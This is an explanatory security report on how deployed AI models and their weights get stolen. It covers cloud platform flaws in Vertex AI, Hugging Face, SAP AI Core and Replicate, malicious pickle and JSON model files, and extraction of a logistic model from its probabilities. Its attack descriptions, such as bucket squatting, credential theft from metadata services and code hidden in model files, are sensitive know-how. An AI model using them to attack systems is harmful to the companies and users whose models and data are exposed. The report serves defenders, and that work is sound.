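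Nvidia scored the three flaws at 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 and fixed them in release 25.07. Together they let an attacker take control of the whole server, but a company that rushed to patch only critical flaws would have left all three for later.

### LMDeploy: a request for a picture

LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves models that can answer questions about pictures as well as text. A user can supply a picture's web address, and the server downloads the picture. This can allow server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The MLflow webhook flaw was also of this type.

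As with MLflow, an attacker can use the server to collect credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which may give access to the storage where the insurer keeps its models. The server may also be able to reach internal databases that an outsider can't.

LMDeploy's image loader fetched URLs without checking whether they pointed to internal addresses. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5. Aviatrix, a cloud networking company, lists versions up to 0.12.2 as affected and 0.12.3 as the fixed version.

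GitHub published the advisory on 21 April 2026. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security firm, detected the first attempt to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes later on one of its honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the picture loader to probe the metadata service, Redis and MySQL databases, and an administration page. They also made the server look up an outside domain name, which can confirm that the server is carrying out the attacker's requests even if it returns no reply.

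Sysdig observed that the attacker "did not simply validate the bug and move on" (The Hacker News, 2026). The choice of targets supports this, since the attacker was looking for credentials and other systems near the model server. It is impossible to tell whether they wanted a model. Aviatrix describes the flaw as actively exploited, and a real attacker did use it, but against a decoy machine. The session is therefore evidence of how quickly attackers act on a new advisory, not of harm to a company that runs LMDeploy.

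The insurer would have had about half a day to install the fix, so a team that reviews security updates once a week would usually have been too late.

### LeftoverLocals: memory that the graphics chip didn't clear

An inference server with no flaws of its own can still leak data through the hardware it runs on. Language models usually run on a graphics processor, or GPU, which has small areas of fast working memory, called local memory, where a program copies numbers while it calculates. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), in which some GPUs didn't clear this memory before another program used it.

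To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the victim and share the same GPU. The program reads the GPU's local memory without writing to it first, and saves whatever the previous program left there. By repeating this while a language model is answering a question, the attacker collects fragments of the model's calculation.

On one AMD graphics card, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a task, or about 181 MB per question for a model with 7 billion parameters. They used this data to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

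The researchers demonstrated eavesdropping on a conversation, not copying a private model. They already had the model, so they could capture the numbers entering its last layer and use that layer's published weights to work out the answer. Local memory can hold weights too, so some leakage of them is plausible. But an attacker could not count on recovering all 14 GB of weights in 77 questions, at 181 MB per question, because much of the recovered data consists of intermediate results, and the same pieces may turn up repeatedly and in no useful order.

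The researchers found LeftoverLocals in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Nvidia, whose chips run most large models in data centres, confirmed that its products were not affected. The flaw is therefore less of a danger to rented cloud servers than to phones, laptops and workstations.

The manufacturers' fixes were uneven. Apple included one in its M3 and A17 chips and patched some older devices, but the researchers found that a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still vulnerable in January 2024. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination released a corrected driver to device makers in December 2023. AMD announced a mode that clears the memory between programs and stops them from running on the GPU at the same time. An administrator has to switch it on, so an AMD machine with the latest driver may still not clear the memory.

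## How can a managed cloud platform hand over its customers' models?

The insurer could avoid running its own inference server by renting a managed platform, such as Google's Vertex AI. It would upload its model, and Google would supply the machines, install security updates and run the model to answer policyholders' questions. Google would also be responsible for fixing flaws like Bleeding Llama. But the model would run on machines the insurer can't inspect, under an account the insurer didn't create, and on some platforms alongside other companies' models.

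### Whose account does the model run under?

Google Cloud groups each customer's storage, programs and permissions into a project. The insurer's project would hold its case files and model registry. Vertex AI does most of its work in separate tenant projects, which Google owns and uses to host the infrastructure for its services. According to *ModeLeak*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Vertex AI tunes the model in one tenant project, runs the customer's training code in another and deploys the finished model in a third.

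In these tenant projects, training programs have to read the insurer's case files and inference servers have to load its model weights, so Google runs these programs under service identities that it creates and manages. The identities that access a customer's own project are called service agents. A program gets the credentials for one of these identities from the metadata service, which is at the kind of internal address that the MLflow webhook flaw exposed.

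The metadata service gives those credentials to any code on the machine. On a managed platform, customers supply much of the code, as training scripts, containers and model files that can run code as they load. An attacker who gets code onto the platform needs no bug to run it, because the platform is built to run customers' code. The attacker's code can then read whatever the service identity can read, which may be every storage bucket in the project, even if the attacker's own account can't open any.

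### ModeLeak: an insider's job and a poisoned model

In November 2024 Unit 42 reported two separate flaws in Vertex AI. One began with permission to create a custom job, which is customer code that Vertex AI runs during training. A data scientist at the insurer would normally have this permission, but she might not have permission to open the buckets where other teams keep their models and data.

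The researchers created a job that gave them a command line on the training machine, and collected the service agent's credentials. The agent could read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the project, and could open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Permission to train models had therefore given the researchers access to all of the project's data, including any checkpoints or finished weights in the buckets. They also downloaded some of Google's internal container images (the packages from which containers start), which their original account couldn't open. They couldn't work out how much of Google's code this exposed.

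An outsider could exploit the other flaw by publishing a tampered model in a public repository and waiting for one of the insurer's data scientists to deploy it. To test this, the researchers exported an ordinary model from their own registry, replaced its container image with one of their own, and deployed the altered version. This gave them a command line in the tenant project, under the service account that Vertex AI uses to answer requests.

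That account had read-only access, and the researchers' attempts to create, change and delete things in the project's clusters (groups of machines that run containers together) all failed. But read access is enough to steal models. The researchers downloaded the container images of all the deployed models in the project, including ones that other teams had deployed. They then listed the tenant project's storage buckets, found that Vertex AI had put a copy of each deployed model there, and copied those too. They traced the copies back to models in their own registry by matching identification numbers.

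Some of the buckets also held adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google's console, the web page where customers manage their projects, greyed out the export button for these models. This blocked exports through the console but didn't restrict what the service account could read from storage.

The insurer's adapter is worth stealing because its base model is public. If the insurer had tuned a model whose weights Google does not release, a thief would have no base model to add the adapter to. Unit 42 warns that the adapter could still reveal sensitive information about the fine-tuning. That is plausible, but Unit 42's test did not demonstrate it.

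Unit 42 did all of this inside its own test project. It copied only its own models and does not report reaching any other customer's. By the grades used earlier, these are demonstrated flaws. Google has fixed what Unit 42 calls "these specific issues", but research from 2026 suggests that the fixes may have been narrow.

### Pickle in the Middle: uploading a model to a stranger's bucket

An attacker must have an employee's account or rely on an employee's mistake to use either ModeLeak flaw against the insurer. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a later Unit 42 report, describes an attack that requires neither and starts from the attacker's own Google Cloud project.

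The flaw was in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, the library developers use to control Vertex AI from their own programs. When a developer uploads a model to the registry, the SDK puts the files in a staging bucket, and Google's service agent collects them from there. If the developer didn't name a bucket, the SDK built a name from the project's ID and the data centre's region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, and created one if it didn't.

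No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, whoever owns them. An attacker who knew the insurer's project ID could work out the name and create the bucket first, a technique known as bucket squatting. The SDK checked that the bucket existed but not that it belonged to the insurer's project, so it would have uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket without a warning.

The attack works only if the insurer has no default staging bucket in that region yet and its developers rely on the default name. Project IDs are often easy to find publicly. The attacker must also open the bucket to any logged-in Google Cloud user, so that the insurer's SDK can write to it and Google's service agent can read from it.

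Hadad went further and replaced the uploaded model with a malicious file before the service agent collected it. An automatic program did this, because a person would have been too slow:

| Time after upload | Event in the test |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The victim's model, a file of 601 bytes, is in the attacker's bucket |
| 804 milliseconds | The attacker's program detects it |
| 1,433 milliseconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
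| 2,460 milliseconds | Google's service agent reads the malicious file |

The attacker has about two and a half seconds to swap the file. Meeting that deadline is necessary to run code but not to steal the victim's model, which has already leaked when the upload finishes (top of the table). An attacker who only wants a copy can leave the file alone. The service agent would then collect the genuine model, the insurer's deployment would work as usual, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

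The model's size doesn't protect it either. RAND's argument that terabytes of weights are easier to monitor depends on somebody moving them without permission. Here the insurer's own developer starts the transfer on purpose, and it goes to an ordinary Google storage address.

An attacker who wins the race can get more than one model. The malicious file was a pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program loads it. When the victim deployed the model, the code sent Hadad's server the credentials of the service account used to answer requests. Hadad could then list the names of the datasets and tables in the victim's BigQuery and read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. ModeLeak had exploited the same kind of account in the same way, and whatever Google changed in 2024 did not stop an intruder in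 one deployment from reading the models in others in 2026.

Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the SDK, the second of which was the newest at the time, and Unit 42 reported it to Google on 5 March 2026. Google's fix came in two parts:

- Version 1.144.0, of 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name, so that an attacker can't predict it.
- Version 1.148.0, of 15 April, added the missing check on who owns the bucket.

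The three releases between 1.140.0 and 1.144.0 presumably had the flaw as well, because 1.144.0 was the first version to add the random string. The SDK runs on the customer's side, so the insurer has to upgrade to 1.148.0 or later itself. It can also avoid the default staging bucket by naming its own.

Google had already dealt with predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, the platform's tool for tracking training runs. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for that flaw, lists versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0 as affected. According to Google's description, an outsider with no account in the victim's project could use the flaw for "model theft", to run code and to tamper with models. It is unusual for a vendor to name model theft as a consequence, since most of the advisories for MLflow and Ollama mention only "arbitrary files" or "memory".

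The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. Unlike the ZenML flaw, it was in a hosted service and customers had nothing to install, but it still received an identifier. CISA's assessment, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists exploitation as "none". Google published the entry on 20 February 2026, thirteen days before Unit 42 reported the same weakness in the upload function.

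### Do the broad default permissions remain?

The bucket flaws came from missing checks, which Google could add, but the permissions of its service identities are a matter of design. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, dated 31 March 2026 by OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), tests these permissions in Agent Engine, a newer part of the platform. Agent Engine runs AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use for a task.

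The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service, and deployed it in a controlled environment. Anyone who sent the agent a message got back the credentials of its service agent, the account it ran under. By default, that account could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. For the insurer, that would include any bucket where its developers stage models for the registry. Even an agent that only looks up claim numbers would therefore run under an account that can copy the insurer's weights.

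The credentials also gave access to private collections of container images in a project owned by Google. The researchers downloaded images containing the code that runs Agent Engine and saw the names of other images they hadn't known about. These images belong to Google rather than to another customer, but an attacker could study the code for further flaws.

In January, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security firm XM Cyber, had shown another way to take over the same service agent. A user with permission to update an existing agent could do so by adding a malicious tool to that agent. This gave access to the agent's stored conversations as well as the storage buckets. The user didn't need permission to use any of the insurer's storage, because Vertex AI accepted the update from a public bucket in anyone's account.

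Their other finding concerns Ray, the system for dividing training jobs among machines, which Google offers as part of Vertex AI. A user with the read-only Viewer role could click a link on a Ray cluster's page and open a command line with root privileges on the cluster's main machine. From there they could collect the credentials of the Custom Code Service Agent and use them to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data.

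This is the same service agent as in ModeLeak's custom-job flaw. In 2024 an attacker needed permission to create a job to take over the agent, but in 2026 permission to view a cluster was enough. Google may well have fixed the flaw that Unit 42 reported in 2024, but it left the agent with broad access to the project's data.

The account's permissions and the token's scope (the set of Google services it works with) separately limit what an intruder can do with a token. Both sets of researchers found cases where one limit made up for a weakness in the other, though neither limit protected the storage buckets. The Custom Code Service Agent had permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but Shparaga and Hasson couldn't use that permission because the token's scope didn't cover such requests. The Agent Engine token had a scope that covered Gmail and Google Drive, but by default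 the account had no permission to open anyone's mail or files.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. It was more cooperative with Unit 42, revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. It confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering Google's production images, which rules out one way of attacking many customers at once. Google has since changed the deployment process that the researchers used, but neither report says that it narrowed the default permissions.

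Google's position has some merit. An agent may need any of a customer's files, and Google can't know in advance which ones. A customer who lets somebody update an agent is also trusting that person to run code. This argument is much weaker for Ray, because a company that gives an auditor a role called Viewer doesn't expect the auditor to be able to overwrite its training data.

The advice to bring one's own account is sound, and following it would limit a theft to the files that one agent uses. But it protects only customers who read the documentation and act on it. Ollama's maintainers similarly left operators to put a filter in front of their servers.

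### Reaching other customers' models

In the Vertex AI research, an intruder who got code running could read only one customer's models, because each tenant project held models from a single customer. Some other platforms have run many customers' code on one shared cluster. In 2024, researchers at Wiz tested three such platforms by signing up as ordinary customers and supplying their own code. All three used Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines.

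| Platform | What failed to separate customers | What Wiz could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running models | A model's container could take on the identity of the machine beneath it | Secrets stored in the shared cluster |
| Hugging Face, building apps | One image store served many customers without limits on each | Customers' app images, to read or overwrite |
| SAP AI Core | Customers could bypass a network filter, and internal services had no passwords | Models, datasets, code and cloud credentials |
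| Replicate | A model's container shared a network connection with a trusted program | The queue of customers' requests and answers |

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models, and it also runs them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, Wiz published its findings about the platform on 4 April. Its researchers hid code in a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the ones it considers dangerous, but at the time it still ran them. When the researchers asked their model a question, the code ran inside Hugging Face's cluster on Amazon's cloud.

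Wiz found that the container, which should have had very few permissions, could contact Amazon's metadata service and get the credentials of the whole machine. To use these in the cluster, the researchers also needed the cluster's name. They couldn't guess it, but the machine's account had permission to look it up. Acting as the machine, they could list the other containers in the cluster and read secrets stored there.

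Wiz concluded that it could have accessed other customers' private models. That is likely, since secrets in a shared cluster often give access to the storage behind it, but in its published demonstration Wiz only obtained the secrets. The two settings that made the attack possible were defaults or common misconfigurations on Amazon's service, and Wiz had seen them so often that it kept a list of what to try.

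Hugging Face's app hosting had a simpler flaw. While the platform built a customer's app, code in the build could reach the internal store of container images, which let any build download or replace other customers' images. If the insurer had packaged a model inside its app, the image would have contained the model.

Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues and strengthened the isolation of the areas where models run. It continued to accept pickle files because so many of its users depend on them, but didn't rule out ending support later. Wiz worked with the company throughout. In a separate incident in July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face.

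Wiz got furthest at SAP AI Core, the German business software company SAP's service for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes five bugs. All of a customer's network traffic had to go through a proxy, which filtered it to keep the customer's code away from SAP's internal network. SAP stopped customers from running containers as root, but it let them use the proxy's user account. The filter didn't apply to the proxy itself, so code running under that account could send traffic anywhere.

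The researchers found that many services on the internal network accepted requests from anyone who could reach them. Six shared file systems needed no password and held code and training datasets, sorted by customer. A logging server exposed the keys to its own storage. A server for installing software required no login, and the researchers used it to install a program with administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have copied models, datasets and code from other customers' containers.

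The attacker could also have read the cloud credentials that customers had given SAP to fetch their data. The researchers confirmed this with the credentials in their own account, which gave access to their storage at Amazon and two other services. The insurer might use SAP AI Core for one small project and keep its best models at Amazon. If the credentials it gave SAP also give access to those models, the attacker can copy them without finding a flaw in Amazon's cloud.

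Wiz reported its first findings to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP released a fix on 16 February. Twelve days later Wiz bypassed the fix with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz said the research had not compromised any customer's data. Wiz argues that passwords on the internal services would have reduced a takeover of the whole platform to a minor incident. The missing passwords seem to matter more than the bug in the proxy, because a platform that runs strangers' code should expect some of it to get past the first barrier.

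At Replicate, another site for sharing and running models, the researchers reached other customers' models but could not copy them. Their container had no service identity that would have let them control the cluster, but it shared a network connection with director, a trusted program that passes requests to the model. Director's traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it and insert their own commands into a connection that director had already logged in to.

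According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the connection led to a queue that held many customers' requests. The researchers altered a request from a second account of their own, and the queue sent the question and the answer to their server. They could also change the answer before it reached the user. An attacker could have used the queue to read other customers' questions and to query their private models, which strangers normally can't do. This would give the attacker the answers that model extraction requires, though it is not model theft, because the weights never pass through the queue.

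Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) write in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that the company knew it had to encrypt director's traffic, but put the work off because it believed that the containers' networks were separate. It had missed that director and the model shared a network. On 2 February, less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the privileges that let a model's container read raw network traffic. It had encrypted the traffic by 20 February, and it found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

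*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) shows the researchers reaching Replicate's request queue again, this time through a flaw that let code in a container read the host machine's files. Many other cloud providers were also vulnerable. The presentation lists private prompts among the data at risk. The queue apparently still handled requests for many customers' models, so this one flaw was enough to expose them all again.

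## Why can opening one model file expose all the others?

Two of the attacks on cloud platforms relied on pickles, files that can run hidden code when a program loads them. Pickle comes with Python, the language most machine learning developers use.

A running program holds a model as a web of linked objects, such as layers, settings and grids of weights. A file is just a string of bytes, so the program has to flatten the objects to save them. The Python documentation's *pickle* page calls this pickling, and calls the reverse process unpickling. Palo Alto Networks, the security firm behind Unit 42, describes a pickle as a simple program for reconstructing the objects. For one layer of the insurer's model, the program might run like this:

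1. Read the numbers that follow.
2. Find the function with this name, which turns numbers into a grid of weights.
3. Call the function with those numbers.
4. Attach the resulting grid to the first layer.

As Batchelder explains in *Pickle's nine flaws*, the pickle stores only the function's name, and Python looks for existing code with that name. This doesn't make the file safe, because the existing code includes functions that run operating system commands. An attacker can write a pickle that names one of those functions in step 2 and supplies a command in place of the numbers. Python then runs the command while it loads the file, before anyone uses the model. The rest of the file can hold a genuine model that works as expected.

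The Python documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust. JFrog argues that a library doesn't need a CVE identifier for running code from a pickle, since the format allows this by design and there is nothing to fix. A company that searches CVE lists for dangerous software will therefore find little about the most common danger in model files.

### What the hidden code can reach

The hidden code runs inside the program that opened the file, and has the same permissions. At the insurer, the damage would depend on who opened it:

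| Who opens the file | What the code could reach |
|---|---|
| A data scientist on her laptop | Her files and her saved password for the model registry |
| An automatic pipeline that tests and deploys models | The registry, and the machines where new models go |
| An inference server | Every model it has loaded, and any storage its service identity can read |

Even if the insurer's own models are in the safest format available, an attacker who is already inside its systems can copy the files without loading them. Opening one malicious pickle file from a stranger can therefore expose models that were never stored as pickles.

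Tools written in other languages have the same problem. H2O, a machine learning platform written in Java, had a flaw (CVE-2024-6960) that let an imported model run code. JFrog traced the flaw to a Java function, known to be risky, that H2O used to rebuild the model's hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training).

### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face advises users to keep pickles out of production and use safetensors, a format it developed as a replacement. A safetensors file begins with a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor and can also hold text labels. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader copies into memory. The format gives the loader no way to call a function. The user's program must already contain the code for the model's architecture.

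In March 2023 two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none rated high severity. The most notable was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could make a single file that one program read as a safetensors model and another read as a different model. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files. The audit found no way to run code by loading a safetensors file, though a one-week audit can't rule out other bugs.

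PyTorch instead kept pickle but restricted it. Its "weights only" setting, now the default, lets a file rebuild only tensors and simple values. JFrog found that models in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that packages a model with its program, could still overwrite files anywhere on the disk when somebody used them, even if they had been loaded with this setting on. An attacker could use this to replace a pickle file that another program would open later.

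Data-only files can also trigger bugs in the programs that read them. The GGUF files in the Bleeding Llama attack ran no code, but they made Ollama copy other users' data out of memory.

### The converter that opened the dangerous files

Hugging Face offered a conversion service to help people move to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository that held a PyTorch model. The service loaded the model, saved its weights as safetensors, and used an official bot account to propose the new file to the repository's owner.

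The service had to open a pickle before converting it, and it did so without restrictions. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security firm HiddenLayer on 21 February 2024, describes submitting a model with hidden code to the live service. The code ran and contacted a server outside Hugging Face, so an attacker could have sent data out the same way.

The service ran in a container, which gave the rest of Hugging Face some protection. But the container also held the bot's access token, which an attacker could have used to propose changes in the bot's name to any repository on the site. Owners were used to accepting the bot's changes. It had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

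HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and showed that a visitor's code could alter the program for later visitors. It concluded that an attacker could tamper with every model submitted afterwards. If a user converted a private repository, the attacker could steal that user's token and read all the private models it gave access to. The researchers did not take the bot's token or try this on real users, so the theft of private models is an inference, but a convincing one, since the code was already running where the service handled those tokens.

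Dahlgren and colleagues had warned about the conversion script almost a year earlier. They didn't know whether Hugging Face ran it on its own site, so they left the problem's severity undetermined. They recommended warning users and, in the longer term, either restricting how the script loaded pickles or removing it. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, and the audit marked the problem as resolved. A warning may help a developer who runs the script by hand, but it doesn't protect a web service that opens strangers' files automatically.

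### When JSON names a function

A file of weights is incomplete without the architecture, so some formats store both. Many of these formats describe the architecture in JSON, a plain text format for lists and named values. Because JSON contains no code, developers often assume that a model stored this way is safe to open.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They chose five widely used frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs for sharing models (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). They first compared how each framework saves models and what its documentation promises.

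| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of calculations | Yes, by design |
| Keras in "safe mode" | Weights and a JSON description of the model | It shouldn't, but researchers found ways |
| Skops, for scikit-learn | A JSON description of the model's objects | It shouldn't, but researchers found ways |
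| ONNX | Weights and calculations from a fixed list | Unlikely |
| PyTorch, weights only | A pickle limited to tensors and simple values | Not by design |

The researchers then read the source code of Keras and Skops, the two tools that were advertised as secure and stored a complete model. They found six flaws, which received seven CVE identifiers. Each flaw let a file run code on the user's machine.

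| Flaw | What went wrong | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 (Keras) | The JSON could name an ordinary Python function as a layer | 7.3 | Keras 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 (Keras) | The JSON could call Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | 8.6 | Stricter checks and a list of banned functions |
| CVE-2025-9905 (Keras) | Keras ignored safe mode for files in an older format | 7.3 | Keras 3.11.3 |
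| CVE-2025-54413 (Skops) | Skops checked the type of an object but not which of its functions the file requested | 8.7 | Skops 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54412 (Skops) | Skops checked a function's full name but used only part of it | 8.7 | Skops 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54886 (Skops) | While writing a model's documentation page, Skops could switch to a pickle-based loader without warning | 8.4 | Skops 0.13.0 |

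Four of the six flaws come from the way Keras and Skops turn JSON into working objects. JSON can hold a function's name, and if the loader looks up the name and calls the function, the result is the same as with a pickle. The other two flaws come from support for older formats that can carry code.

These results disprove the claim that a model is safe to open because its file contains data instead of code, but files that hold only weights may still be safe. Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors, a weights-only format, for future work, and the flaws they found all depend on features that a plain weights file lacks. However, users of a weights-only file have to get the architecture from somewhere else, and code from an untrustworthy source reintroduces the risk.

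Google's security team declined to act on the flaw involving the older Keras format. It told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras maintainers fixed the flaw anyway. Their fixes may reach users slowly, because some 2023 versions of Keras still had more downloads than most newer releases.

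The name "safe mode" seems to reassure people. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and showed them two versions of the same Keras script. With safe mode off, 44 worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With it on, eight did. The drop is large, though the sample was small and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts.

Almost three quarters of those surveyed also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning, and it labelled the two files that exploited Skops's JSON flaws "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

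### Settings that run as code

A library can be unsafe even when the safetensors file it loads is harmless. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks described flaws that caused three libraries to run a model's metadata, the settings stored with its weights, as instructions.

All three libraries relied on Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta. Hydra reads the name of a class, a template for a kind of object, from a settings file and creates an object of that class. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra would also accept the name of any function and call it. An attacker could therefore take a popular model, change its settings and publish it as an improved version.

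| Library | Publisher | Where the settings were | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Nvidia | In an archive with the weights | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| uni2TS | Salesforce | In a separate file beside the safetensors file | 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| ml-flextok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | In a separate file, or in the header of the safetensors file itself | June 2025 |

Uni2TS and ml-flextok worked only with safetensors, the format Hugging Face recommends, but a developer using either library could still have loaded a model that let an attacker take over the machine. Both libraries passed the model's settings to Hydra without checking them, although the safetensors loader itself ran no code.

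Hydra's maintainers responded with a list of banned functions. Palo Alto Networks found the list easy to bypass, because Python code can often reach one function under several names and Hydra compared the names before looking them up. Nvidia's fix for NeMo looks up the name first, then checks that the result belongs to an approved module. Checks against path traversal likewise need to resolve the path before checking it.

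The NeMo flaw had probably existed since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format in January 2026. By December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no malicious files that exploited any of the three libraries. It also found that almost 50 of the libraries used by models on Hugging Face relied on Hydra in some way. That doesn't make them all vulnerable, since a library can use Hydra safely if it never gives Hydra settings from an untrusted source.

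### Models that need their author's code

Some models have parts that standard libraries don't include. Their authors publish Python files that define these parts, and anyone who uses the model has to run those files. In the widely used transformers library, users allow this by turning on the option `trust_remote_code`. The author's code then runs with all of the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in.

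Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted these models on five hubs:

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Share of the hub | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | about 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | about 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | about 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | all | 26 |
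| OpenMMLab | 16 | all | 16 |

The repositories with custom code add up to 46,097, which the study reports as around 45,000. On the three large hubs, the study counted a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained a Python file with one of several typical names. Some of these models may load without their own code, so the true number is probably a little lower.

The researchers worked out which Python files could run while a model loads, which left 67,009 of the original 128,487. They checked these with four tools. Bandit and Semgrep search code for risky patterns, CodeQL also traces how data moves through a program, and YARA looks for signatures of known malware. On Hugging Face the results were:

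| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common alert | Share of the tool's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 | Use of `assert`, a line that stops the program if a condition is false | 78% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 | Use of the NumPy library in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 | A secret that an attacker might guess by timing comparisons | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 | The signature of a file format for 3D drawings | 83% |

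Most of these alerts are not flaws that an attacker could exploit. An `assert` line is at worst untidy, and a drawing format is not malware. Code that loads a model rarely has a password to compare, so the 34,132 timing alerts are probably less serious than they look. The word "token" probably explains them, since it means a kind of password in security and a piece of text in language models. A tool that searches for secrets by name would confuse the two. Bandit's 10,097 alerts about passwords written into the code may have the same cause.

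Semgrep's results are more relevant, since about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialisation, but they are still hard to interpret. If a repository's code opens a pickle from the same repository, the repository's author gains nothing by hiding an attack in the pickle, because the user has already agreed to run the author's code. But the weakness matters if somebody else can replace the pickle.

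A low number of alerts doesn't mean the code is safe either. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL mainly find coding mistakes, and an attacker can write malicious code that contains none. For example, a few ordinary lines that read a saved password and send it to a web address may not match any rule.

Attackers have already used this approach. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that the firm found on 7 May 2026 among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. The copy had a nearly identical description and a loading script that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows machines. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because the files did no harm until somebody ran the script. But if one of the insurer's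 data scientists had run it, the thief could have taken her saved registry password.

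## How can a leak make a model cheaper to rebuild from its answers?

Model extraction, or rebuilding a model from its answers, costs less when each answer reveals more. A plain "yes" reveals much less than a probability with several decimal places, so a leak that adds detail to the answers can make extraction cheaper.

### Three answers and three parameters

Alongside its language model, the insurer might use a much smaller model to decide which claims an investigator should check. This model has two inputs: x₁, the number of claims the customer has made before, and x₂, the number of years they have been a customer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total t into a probability p that the claim needs checking:

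t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0.5, so that earlier claims raise suspicion and long custom lowers it. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can still reverse the second formula, because t = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each probability the model returns then gives the attacker one linear equation:

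| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first equation gives b, and subtracting b from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out which claims would escape the investigator. If the probabilities were rounded to one decimal place (0.6, 0.9 and 0.4), the attacker would still get close, with weights of about 1.8 and −0.8 and a constant of about 0.4.

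A logistic model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 independent answers are enough to find them all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, on models they had trained on public or made-up data. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send requests to a service. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked models in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, and used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy one that recognised handwritten digits.

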